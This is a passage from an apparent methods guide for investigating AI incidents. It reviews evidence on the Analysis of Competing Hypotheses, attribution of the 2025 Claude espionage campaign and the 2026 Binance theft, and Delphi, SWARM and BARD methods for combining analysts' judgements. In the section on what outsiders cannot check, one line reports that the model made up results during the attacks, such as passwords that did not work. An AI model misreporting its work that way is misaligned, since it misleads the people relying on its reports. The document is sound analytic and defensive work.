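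These results weaken the original argument for ACH. Heuer designed it for analysts who look only for confirmation, but most of the Dutch analysts already used a better approach than the ACH rule. The filled-in matrix may have helped them, though, by showing them the contrary evidence. Someone investigating their own company's model would have to find contrary evidence themselves, and might have reasons not to search thoroughly.

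### Uncertain and repeated evidence

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence than the exact percentages in the detainee task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included statements with words such as "likely", and claims from informants with the kind of codes intelligence agencies use to rate a source's reliability and the information's credibility.

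Because the cases had no known answers, the researchers measured whether each participant's judgements were coherent. Participants first said what probability they attached to each term, for example how often a "likely" claim would be true. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to work out what each person's figures implied and compared the result with that person's final judgement. They also measured coherence in several other ways, such as whether people gave the same answer to two cases with the same structure but different details.

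ACH users did no better on any of these tests. People in both groups gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, answered matching cases inconsistently, and changed their minds less than the evidence warranted. ACH users also treated some evidence as favouring one hypothesis when it favoured neither. This experiment was larger than the one with British analysts, and it used evidence more like the material in an incident file. However, it measured coherence, so it supports the earlier finding about accuracy only indirectly.

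Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an experiment they published with Irwin in the same year. People acting as analysts judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their judgements became less coherent and were not significantly more accurate than a control group's. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information once a person knew the first, but ACH users tended to rate them as two separate pieces of evidence. This tendency became stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

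The likely reason is that each item gets its own row, and nothing in the matrix links the rows. An analyst of the Toyooka bus crash might enter the city's statement, a newspaper article based on it and a database entry based on the article. All three would count for or against each hypothesis, though only the city had first-hand information. The analyst could avoid this by recording each item's original source and giving all items from the same source a single row.

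### The dispute over the evidence

Reviewers have drawn very different conclusions from this research. In a 2017 review of 12 core structured techniques, the intelligence scholar Stephen Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". A year later, Mandel and colleagues called that conclusion unwarranted. The existing experiments were small, several had no proper control group, and almost none measured accuracy. The findings were also mixed. In the battleship study, for example, only inexperienced people benefited.

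Mandel and colleagues have the more convincing argument. Coulthart wrote before most of the stronger experiments appeared, but even the research available in 2017 did not justify the description "highly credible". Mandel, Dhami and Karvetski produced much of the later unfavourable evidence, and Mandel has long criticised the method, which is a possible concern. But Whitesmith and Maegherman's team also found no benefit, and the battleship study came from researchers who thought their results justified looking for better versions of ACH.

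Defenders can still make three reasonable objections.

#### The tasks are artificial

Real analysts don't receive a complete list of hypotheses, exact percentages and a prisoner who has taken truth serum. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason why ACH should work on harder problems when it fails on an easy one. They suspect that it could do more harm on the harder ones.

The reply is only partly convincing. Heuer argued that people cannot keep several hypotheses and many items of evidence in mind at once, and that they are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. The detainee task hardly tested either claim, because it supplied all four hypotheses and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. In a real incident, ACH might help mainly by making someone write down a cause that the team would otherwise have missed.

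There is very little evidence on this. In two papers that Dhami and colleagues describe, 27 junior engineers used ACH or one of two other techniques, and ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses. But the sample was tiny, and ACH was compared with other structured methods, not with ordinary thinking. The HypoArena test of language models doesn't settle the question either, because the published comparison doesn't separate ACH from the other techniques the models could choose.

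#### The samples are small

The experiments with 24 and 27 people could easily have missed a real benefit. The study of 50 analysts is less likely to have missed one, since its confidence interval allows for an improvement of only about 2 points, and the studies with 191 and 227 participants are less likely still. But those two larger studies used students and members of the public, and the 50 British analysts were early in their careers, had only just learned the method and came from one organisation. No experiment has tested people who have used ACH for years, or people who investigate AI incidents.

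#### The real benefit is the record

Heuer recommended ACH for controversial questions partly because the finished matrix is an audit trail. A colleague who disagrees with a conclusion about Mythos 5, for example, can point to the cell they dispute.

Of the 50 analysts, 25 used ACH, and 9 of those reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Anyone reading the matrix to find out why they had reached that conclusion would have been misled. Heuer would say that these analysts had left something out of the matrix and should add it, but they had not done so. Still, a reviewer can spot such a mismatch only if there is a matrix. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they have one.

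Heuer also hoped the matrix would help groups find exactly where they disagree. In a 2008 study by Convertino and colleagues, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all nine groups and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Every group used ACH, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. But it suggests that a team of like-minded engineers should not rely on a shared matrix to correct their common assumptions.

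### A more defensible version

An incident team can keep the matrix and drop the scoring rule. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests the main fix as an optional refinement, which is to write in each cell the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule needs these probabilities, and they preserve supporting evidence as well as contrary evidence. The team would also need a row at the top for base rates, one row per original source, and a check that the final probabilities add up to 100%.

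Each change addresses an error that researchers have observed, but the experiments covered here did not test the changes together. The probabilities would often be rough guesses, and a team could bias them as easily as a column of minuses, but they would be easier to challenge. In the Mythos 5 matrix, the team would replace "very inconsistent" with an estimate of how often a model that had attacked only by mistake would carry on after 16 clarifications. If the estimate were 5%, a colleague who thought that was too low could substitute a higher figure and recalculate the result.

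## Attributing misuse to an actor

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, had succeeded in a few cases, and had relied on AI for 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic was answering four separate questions: whether the attackers used an AI system, who they were, what they wanted, and how much difference the AI made. Attributions of misuse often combine these answers in one sentence, so readers with good reason to believe one may accept the others too.

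The questions need different evidence. The company that runs a model can usually answer the first from its own logs. Investigators infer who the attackers were from clues such as their servers and working hours. They infer the purpose from the choice of targets, though spies and extortionists may steal the same files. Logs can't show how much difference AI made, so investigators must estimate what the attackers would have achieved without it.

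### Tools for organising the evidence

Analysts who investigate cyberattacks have several standard structures, most of which predate AI misuse.

| Structure | What the analyst records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Model | The adversary, their capabilities, their infrastructure, the victim, and the links between them | How strongly each link points to one adversary |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Which techniques from a shared catalogue the attackers used | Who they were, since many groups use the same techniques |
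| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques used against AI systems | Who used them, and how much the AI system mattered |
| Admiralty code | A letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility | What probability a grade stands for |
| Confidence words | How sure the analyst is | What evidence lies behind the word |

Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz proposed the Diamond Model in 2013. It diagrams an attack as a diamond with four corners: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. An analyst starts from whichever corner they know, such as a server, and works towards the others, for example by looking for more victims attacked from the same server. This gives the search a direction, but two attacks that share a server may have the same operator or just the same hosting company, and the diagram looks the same in both cases.

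ATT&CK and ATLAS give defenders common names for what attackers do. Techniques that match a known group's past attacks are useful evidence of who is responsible only if few other groups use them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers in the Claude campaign relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, which anyone can obtain.

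MITRE, the non-profit that maintains both catalogues, has an ATT&CK entry for this campaign that lists more than 20 techniques. Every technique is cited to the same source, so the list organises an existing account without adding evidence. One classification seems to go further than that account. MITRE classifies the attackers' servers as machines taken over from somebody else, but Anthropic described them only as dedicated systems, which the attackers could have rented. Another analyst could reasonably have classified them as rented or purchased.

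The Admiralty code grades informants' reports by rating the source and the claim separately, which makes sense because an honest informant can pass on a false rumour. Karvetski and Mandel used three of its grades in their graffiti experiment: A1 (a completely reliable source and a completely credible claim), C3 (fairly reliable, possibly true) and F3 (reliability unknown, possibly true). The code attaches no probabilities to the grades, so the researchers had to ask participants for their own estimates. An F is particularly awkward because nobody can judge the source, but the analyst must still decide how much weight to give the claim.

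A grade also can't be more reliable than the checks behind it. Part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on claims about Iraq's biological weapons programme that an informant code-named Curveball had made up.

### What "high confidence" means

US intelligence standards assign ranges of probability to seven verbal terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, for example, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. "High confidence" describes the quality of the evidence for a judgment rather than its probability, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. In its shorter summary of the Claude campaign, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored but gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether it meant 80% or 99%.

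The best-known figures on how consistently analysts use such words show wide disagreement. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates, recalled that a board of senior analysts agreed in 1951 that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. When Kent later asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Heuer's 1999 book describes a test with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but disagreed widely about other expressions.

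*Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* (2015) concludes from the research that the intelligence agencies' reliance on verbal probabilities is ineffective, and recommends exploring numerical probabilities wherever feasible. Public tests of how consistently analysts use the Diamond Model or ATT&CK are much harder to find, so it is unclear how typical the disagreement over the servers would be.

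### Combining several indicators

Numbers also let an analyst combine evidence properly. Suppose an analyst knows that group A carried out a fifth of similar past attacks. Before the analyst examines a new attack, the odds that A is responsible are 1 to 4. The analyst then finds three indicators, each of which appears in 60% of A's attacks and 15% of other groups' attacks. Each indicator therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, but their combined effect depends on where they came from.

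| How the three indicators are related | Odds that A is responsible | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two of them repeat one source | 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All three repeat one source | 1/4 × 4 = 1 to 1 | 50% |

A report that lists the three indicators as bullet points would look the same in each case. The experiments on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses suggest that a matrix with one row per item would not show the difference either.

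Many indicators overlap only partly. Suppose an analyst notes that the attackers kept office hours and then that they did not work at weekends. People who keep office hours usually take weekends off, whoever employs them. If 90% of group A's office-hours operators take weekends off, compared with 80% of other groups' office-hours operators, the
second indicator adds a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to the first. The weight of each new indicator depends on how much more probable it is if group A is responsible than if another group is, given the indicators already listed.

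Doubts about a source also weaken an indicator. Suppose a source reports correctly 80% of the time whether an indicator is present. The chance of a positive report is then 56% if A is responsible (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 29% if A is not (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2). The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.9. A team that converted its Admiralty grades into probabilities could make this adjustment for every item.

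Likelihood ratios can go out of date, too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to require skilled teams. Suppose 80% of government attacks and 10% of criminal attacks once looked sophisticated, for a ratio of 8. If AI raises those figures to 90% and 60%, the ratio drops to 1.5. An analyst who keeps using the old ratio will blame governments too often.

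### Can analysts learn this?

*Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) tested a brief tutorial on 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. The tutorial taught them to replace percentages with counts of cases and to draw the counts as a tree. For the example above, an analyst would imagine 100 attacks. Group A carried out 20, and the indicator appears in 12 of them. Other groups carried out the other 80, and the indicator appears in 12 of those. So Group A carried out 12 of the 24 attacks with the indicator, or 50%, as in the bottom row of the table.

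The trainees solved eight problems before the tutorial and eight equivalent ones immediately after it. In each, they had to work out which of two groups of equal size a "mystery person" belonged to. They learned whether the person had some attribute, such as being a smoker, and how common it was in each group. They then gave a probability for each group and chose one.

Before the tutorial, 53% of the trainees chose the group they had rated more probable in all eight problems. Afterwards, 83% did. The probabilities they gave the two groups should add up to 100%, and the average total rose from 91% to 99%. The trainees who had done worst before the tutorial improved most.

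Surprisingly, nearly half of them contradicted their own numbers at least once on such simple problems. An analyst would make the same mistake in an attribution by giving group A 40% and group B 60%, then naming A in the headline.

The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practising on eight similar problems rather than from the tutorial. Mandel tested the trainees only straight after the lesson, although in earlier experiments by other researchers, gains from similar diagrams lasted between five weeks and three months.

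The problems were also easier than real attribution in two ways. Because the groups were the same size, someone who ignored base rates could still get every answer right. And each problem had only one clue, so nobody could count the same evidence twice. Some Canadian intelligence courses have since adopted the tutorial. Mandel cautions that Bayes' rule is of limited use to agencies as long as few of their assessments rest on evidence with numerical uncertainties. An AI company could partly solve this problem by collecting statistics on its own past cases.

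### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated it for ten days. It confirmed that a handful of the roughly 30 intrusion attempts had succeeded. Anthropic runs Claude and had the usage logs, so there is little reason to doubt that somebody misused the model. Anthropic's evidence about who did it is much harder to assess.

The full report called the group Chinese and state-sponsored without giving a confidence level or any evidence for the link. The summary added "high confidence". MITRE's entry describes a "likely China nexus" actor, which is a weaker claim about both the country and its government's role. In September 2026, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". Readers cannot tell whether this is just looser wording or the company has become less sure.

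Most of the public evidence for the attribution comes from CyberScoop's interview with Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group's logged activity mostly fell between 9am and 6pm, stopped at weekends and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not reveal.

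The infrastructure overlap could be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. The three timing clues come from one set of logs and partly repeat one another. If the hours were in Chinese time, they would also fit an office in Singapore, Taipei or Perth. The holiday is more specific, though a quiet day can have other causes. Regular hours suggest a salaried job but don't identify the employer. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which would interest many countries' spies and some criminals.

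#### Criticism of the attribution

Outside experts complained mostly about missing information. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* notes that Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it detected the attacks or connected them to China. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said that defenders had not received a single technical indicator or "attribution hint". The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

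Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a more substantive objection, telling CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would probably build its own system instead of using a closely monitored American one. Saade's explanation was that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That may be right, but it shows a risk in attributing motives. If analysts would read secrecy as a sign of a state spying and visibility as a sign of a state sending a message, neither helps establish that a state was involved.

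A later case makes the choice of Claude look less strange. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes an operation from June 2026 that combined Anthropic's coding tool with a Chinese model. The investigators recovered the operators' files and session logs, so their evidence did not depend on an AI company's account. However, this was a different campaign, so the case does not confirm the 2025 attribution.

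As of early December 2026, no outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed who ran the 2025 campaign, though the amount of coverage can easily suggest otherwise. The AI Incident Database has 34 reports on the incident, many of which must rely on Anthropic for the link to China. If an analyst gave each report a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and treated the reports as independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 26 and raise a 20% probability to 86%, even if no journalist had independent evidence.

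#### How much of the work AI did

Anthropic estimated from the volume, speed and pattern of requests that AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. It first wrote in the summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, so the correction does not undermine the claim that software was driving the attack. But ordinary scripts can also work at that speed, so an analyst cannot tell from speed alone how many decisions the model made.

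The percentage also depends on what counts as work. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the system that directed Claude and that this was the hardest part of the operation, but the 80 to 90% figure excludes that work. At least four later steps required a person to review Claude's output. In two examples from the full report, Claude worked for one to six hours while a person spent 2 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was at most about 14%, but they used it to decide whether to go ahead.

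AI's share of the work also differs from what Anthropic's 2026 report calls uplift, meaning how much more harm the attackers caused with AI than they would have without it. Klein gave an estimate of uplift when he said the operation would otherwise have taken about ten people. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, objected that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) describes outside researchers as much more measured than Anthropic about the campaign's significance. Their doubts are compatible with the 90% figure, since an AI can do most of the work in an attack that conventional software could have carried out almost as well.

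### The Binance theft

Public argument over the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 has been more about AI's role than about the culprit. The FBI published its attribution two days after the theft. In the statement Radcliffe quotes, the bureau said North Korea "was responsible" and gave no confidence level. The Secret Service also blamed North Korea, but the two agencies had investigated together, so their statements are not independent findings.

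The FBI had a much higher base rate than the 20% in the worked example. Greig cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. If an analyst started with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of North Korea, a single indicator with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 92%.

The 90% figure measures the value stolen rather than the number of thefts, and value is probably the better guide for a theft this large. But Chainalysis published the figure on the weekend after the attack, so the total may include the $6.3 billion from Binance. If it does, using the figure as a base rate for the Binance case is circular. The figure also depends on earlier attributions, including some by the FBI, so any mistakes in those would affect it.

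The FBI published the addresses that held the stolen funds, which outsiders could check. Elliptic, another analysis firm, followed the money through about 12,000 digital wallets, but such tracing doesn't show who controls each wallet. The threat researcher Michael Barnhart told Greig that the hacking group, TraderTraitor, quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, so people who think they are watching North Koreans are actually watching the launderers. Barnhart considers the speed of this handover unusual even among North Korean hackers, so it may help identify the group. Still, outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that led the FBI to name TraderTraitor.

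#### Three different claims about AI

Accounts of AI's role vary widely, partly because they concern different AI systems. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports Binance's account, in which an internal AI tool was one of several things the attackers used. Landymore (2026) blames employees' use of AI to write software in the headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Elliptic's co-founder considered whether an AI agent was laundering the money, but thought conventional automation with human oversight was more likely.

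In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal tries to separate these claims. According to Segal, the only new element was that the attackers used Binance's tool on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." The distinction is useful, but Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls and, as far as the article indicates, was not involved in the investigation.

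Even if Segal is right, the AI tool could have made a large difference. The whole theft depended on the tool if the attackers needed those computers and had no other way to reach them, but the tool made no difference to the outcome if they had an equally good alternative. For a case in between, suppose the attack had a 60% chance of succeeding with the tool and would have had a 45% chance without it. The tool then raised the chance of success by 15 percentage points, and about a quarter of successful attacks of this kind would have failed without it.

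So AI may have done most of the work in the espionage campaign without being essential, whereas the Binance theft may have depended on AI even though AI did very little of the work. An incident template with a single field for "level of AI involvement" could not record that difference. It would need separate fields for AI's share of the work and the estimated result without AI, as well as a note of whose AI system it was.

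### What outsiders cannot check

An AI company sees the attackers' requests, the model's answers, the times of activity and the accounts involved. A victim may find traces of an intrusion without ever learning that the attackers used an AI model. The company's evidence is therefore essential, but it is hard for others to check.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude, so it may have missed work that people did with other tools. Claude also sometimes made up results, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Investigators who relied only on the transcripts would therefore overestimate the damage, so they have to confirm each apparent success independently. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because a report of misuse is embarrassing but advertises how capable the model is and how closely the company watches for abuse.

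Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Full logs could expose victims, teach other attackers and reveal how the company detects misuse. Some narrower disclosures would still let others test an attribution:

| Disclosure | What others could test |
|---|---|
| Technical traces of the attack | Whether the same attackers appear in their own records, and whether those records point to the same group |
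| Times of activity, with the time zone | Whether the working hours fit the claimed country better than its neighbours |
| The original source of each indicator | Whether the company counted the same evidence more than once |
| A probability for each suspect considered | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and how accurate the company's attributions prove over time |
| Tasks that AI did, failures, and human decisions | How much difference AI made compared with standard tools |

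Investigators call the traces in the first row indicators of compromise. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the cybersecurity researcher Toby Murray describes them as hard evidence that other defenders can use to look for the same attack. Klein said that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. Private sharing helps those organisations protect themselves, but the public can benefit from their checks only if the organisations report what they found. Anthropic's 2026 report includes sections for such indicators.

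That report also has an example of how a second organisation can help. Anthropic links one group of hackers to Russian state espionage and says this is "consistent with" public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July 2026, based on its own investigation. Microsoft can see things that Anthropic cannot, so its findings could add evidence. But "consistent with" is a low standard, since the same evidence can fit several suspects. If Anthropic had said which findings it reached before reading other companies' work, readers could judge how independent the two accounts are.

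Technical traces alone are not enough to identify an attacker, and some of the best evidence will remain secret. A company could let an outside analyst examine its unpublished logs under a confidentiality agreement. The analyst should receive the evidence and a list of suspects, but not the company's conclusion, and should write down a probability for each suspect before comparing answers with the company.

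## Combining the judgements of several analysts

If an outside analyst and an AI company each assign probabilities to the same list of suspects, someone has to combine the two sets of figures. Colleagues often do this by talking until they agree, which gives the most senior or confident person a lot of influence. Researchers have tested procedures that limit this influence, and the simplest needs only two or three people and some arithmetic.

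### A four-step procedure

1. Each analyst studies the evidence alone and writes down a probability for every hypothesis, with reasons.
2. The analysts exchange their figures and reasons in writing, without names if possible.
3. Each analyst privately revises their figures.
4. Someone averages the revised figures.

The first step guards against anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure you hear. The second brings out evidence that only one person noticed. Leaving names off makes people less afraid of being judged and less inclined to defend a view just because everyone knows it is theirs. Private revision lets people change their minds without embarrassment, or keep a minority view without having to argue for it. Because the last step is arithmetic, the group can reach an answer without anyone having to give in.

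The best-known method for combining several analysts' judgements is the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Ted Gordon developed at RAND in the 1950s. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, they meant it for questions without quantitative data. A moderator collects everyone's opinions and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, and repeats this until the group agrees or reaches a stopping point set in advance.

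*Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group judgement, reports that Delphi has led to better decisions than free discussion on a variety of tasks. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) report more narrowly, in *Individuals vs. BARD*, that Delphi has generally beaten both free discussion and a plain average of people's first answers on short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities. The comparison with the plain average suggests that exchanging reasons improves on averaging alone. But finding the cause of an incident is neither a forecast nor an estimate of a quantity, so Delphi may help less with it.

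The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) closely follows the four steps above and does not require the group to agree. Korb and colleagues list it among the methods for combining uncertain probabilities, such as when an expert can give only a range of 10% to 30%. In a 2018 case study, Hemming and colleagues reported that the protocol improved quantitative judgements in natural resource management.

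### Making the figures add up

Before averaging, it helps to correct any analyst's figures that break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of four hypotheses is true, and an analyst gives them probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Mandel and colleagues replace such figures with the closest set that adds up to 100%, meaning the set with the smallest sum of squared changes. Here, each figure loses 5 points, which leaves 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

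The excess over 100% can't always be subtracted in equal shares, because no probability can fall below zero. If the figures were 90%, 60%, 30% and 0%, the last would stay at zero and the other three would each lose about 27 points.

A simpler method is to divide each figure by the total. The first example becomes about 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. On the tribe problem that Mandel and colleagues gave to 50 British analysts, dividing would have left an average error of 13 points, compared with 15 from subtracting. They caution that you can't tell from one problem which method is better in general, so a team may as well use the easier one.

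Either method greatly reduced the original error of 23 points. The analysts' four figures added up to about 166% on average, so they overstated the typical probability by around 16 points. The correction removes that overstatement but does not improve the ranking of the hypotheses. If an analyst thought the wrong tribe was most likely, that tribe will usually still have the highest probability after the correction.

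The correction, like the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, requires hypotheses that exclude one another. If a missing instruction and faulty training could both have contributed to an incident, the analyst should first reword the hypotheses as "only the instruction", "only the training", "both" and "neither".

### What averaging adds

Mandel and colleagues then used a computer to average the corrected figures within groups drawn at random from the 50 analysts, who had all worked alone. The average of all 50 had an error of 9 points, 61% below the original 23. Most of the gain came from very small groups. Adding a second analyst reduced the error significantly, as did adding a third, but no later addition did. Earlier studies also found most of the benefit with two to five people.

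Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the correct probability is 46% and two analysts say 30% and 60%. They are off by 16 and 14 points, but their average of 45% is off by only 1. If they say 20% and 30%, both are too low, so their errors don't cancel. Their average is then off by 21 points, the same as the average of their errors. The error of the average is therefore never larger than the analysts' average error, though it can easily be larger than the best analyst's error.

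Averaging reduces error even when the members know nothing. Mandel and colleagues put random numbers through the same procedure, and averaging reduced their error by a comparable amount. Random numbers average about 25% for each tribe, which was off by only 13 points on this problem. Most of the reduction in error among the real analysts therefore probably came from extreme answers cancelling out, so it is weak evidence of collective wisdom.

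The rankings are better evidence that the analysts knew something. As the groups grew, their averaged figures came steadily closer to putting the four tribes in the right order, while averaging did not improve random rankings. So the individual analysts had some information about which tribes were more likely, but their mistakes made it hard to see.

Mandel and colleagues also shuffled each analyst's own figures among the four tribes. The shuffled versions were only about 3 points less accurate than the real ones, so the analysts' matching of figures to tribes added little accuracy. Even the average of all 50 analysts' estimates was barely more accurate than copying the tribes' population shares, so a team that averages its estimates still needs to look up the base rate.

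#### Refinements

Mandel and colleagues tried giving more weight to analysts whose original figures were more coherent. Someone who answered 50% for all four tribes, for example, received about 8% of the weight of someone whose figures added up correctly. The weighted average did slightly worse than the unweighted one. Weighting had helped in an earlier study that used general-knowledge questions, perhaps because the more coherent people in that study also knew more of the answers, whereas everybody in the tribe experiment had the same information.

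Another refinement is to make cautious forecasts more extreme. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that intelligence analysts' forecasts were underconfident, and that moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100% removed much of this bias. An organisation needs a record of past judgements and outcomes to know how far to adjust forecasts. Without one, it could make overconfident analysts' forecasts worse.

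### The CREATE platforms

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, funded a more ambitious approach in which groups would reason together online. Its CREATE programme paid four academic teams to build platforms that combined crowdsourcing with structured techniques. One platform, TRACE, used flexible report templates. IARPA planned to test all four against analysts working as usual, but so many of the barely paid volunteers dropped out that it stopped the trial without usable data. The evidence on the platforms therefore comes mainly from the teams that built them.

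#### SWARM

*Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams* (Wright, 2020) reports that IARPA funded only one platform for a second phase, the University of Melbourne's SWARM. Its members work anonymously under animal names, such as "quokka46", and share a chat, a collection of sources and a space for drafts.

In a technique called Contending Analyses, several members of a group draft their own answers to a problem, using whatever methods they like. The others comment on the drafts and rate them, and the group then develops the best one into a joint report. One member might use a matrix of competing hypotheses while another builds a timeline, so the group doesn't have to choose a method before seeing its results.

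*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) describes a large study of professional analysts. Reports written by groups on a crowdsourcing platform scored an average of 1.37 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning than reports the analysts produced with their organisations' normal tools and methods. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a typical report from the platform would score higher than about 91% of the ordinary reports.

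That is a very large improvement in the quality of the reports' reasoning, rather than in how often their conclusions were correct. SWARM also prompts its users to rate drafts on logic, evidence and alternatives, so some of the gain may come from the reports matching what judges of reasoning reward.

It is also unclear how consistently judges grade such reports. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, Van Gelder (2019), a member of the SWARM project, examined a scale for grading American intelligence reports. He found that nobody had published research on whether different raters would score the same report similarly until the project began to investigate in 2017.

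SWARM can handle a large and urgent task. In 2020, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used it for three weeks to write a report on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, which they delivered to the health minister. IARPA presents this as an example of the programme's value, but nobody knows what the same people would have written without the platform.

Wright tried the platform in a small pilot inside an Australian government workplace and then in a larger analysis competition. It supported most aspects of teamwork but was weak in accountability, efficiency and communication. Technical and cultural obstacles hindered everyday use, and Wright thought the platform would be more immediately useful for training.

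#### BARD

BARD, the platform from a team led by Monash University, helps a group build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. When the user enters a new fact, the software updates all the other probabilities.

The calculation is useful because people find some of these updates hard. Suppose a sprinkler runs on 30% of nights, rain falls independently on 20%, and either one always leaves the lawn wet. If you find the lawn wet, the probability that the sprinkler ran rises from 30% to 68%. If you then learn that it rained, the probability falls back to 30%, because the rain fully explains the wet grass. In the same way, a network can represent an incident with several possible causes that don't exclude one another, a case that the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses handles badly.

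The BARD platform combines Bayesian networks with a form of Delphi (*BARD*, 2020). Members choose the variables, draw the arrows, enter the probabilities, test the network and write a report. At each step, they must publish their own work before seeing anyone else's. They can then discuss and revise it at their own pace, without waiting for a moderator to summarise each round. This is faster than ordinary Delphi, but members see one another's answers directly, which may bring back some of the influence that Delphi is meant to remove.

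Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people to use BARD in teams or to work alone with Google's office software. The experiment began with 25 teams and 58 individuals. The individuals also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations in the written justification.

| Problem | Individuals' average score | BARD teams' average score | Points available |
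|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

The effect sizes ranged from 1.4 to 2.2. About half the participants in each condition had dropped out by the end, and the active teams averaged about five people. Korb and colleagues also disguised some reports as the other kind to test whether the markers favoured BARD's distinctive format, and found no sign of this.

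The cyberattack problem comes closest to the work of people who investigate AI misuse. Its main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give a second piece of evidence that may share the errors of the first. BARD's advantage was smallest there, and the teams still missed most of the points. (Low scores are partly normal with this kind of marking, because people leave out observations that seem obvious to them.)

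All three problems were ideally suited to Bayesian networks and came with the necessary probabilities. A team investigating an incident would have to estimate those probabilities itself, and BARD's designers did not test how well groups do that.

### The group or the structure?

Both main experiments gave people colleagues and a structured tool together, so neither can show which one helped. The BARD researchers tried to separate the two effects in two smaller experiments.

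| Comparison | What changed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| SWARM groups against analysts' normal methods | Group and structure | 1.37 |
| BARD teams against individuals with office software | Group and structure | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Individuals with BARD against individuals with a word processor | Structure only | 0.8 |
| Individuals before and after seeing other people's network diagrams | Feedback from others | 0.5 to 1.3 |

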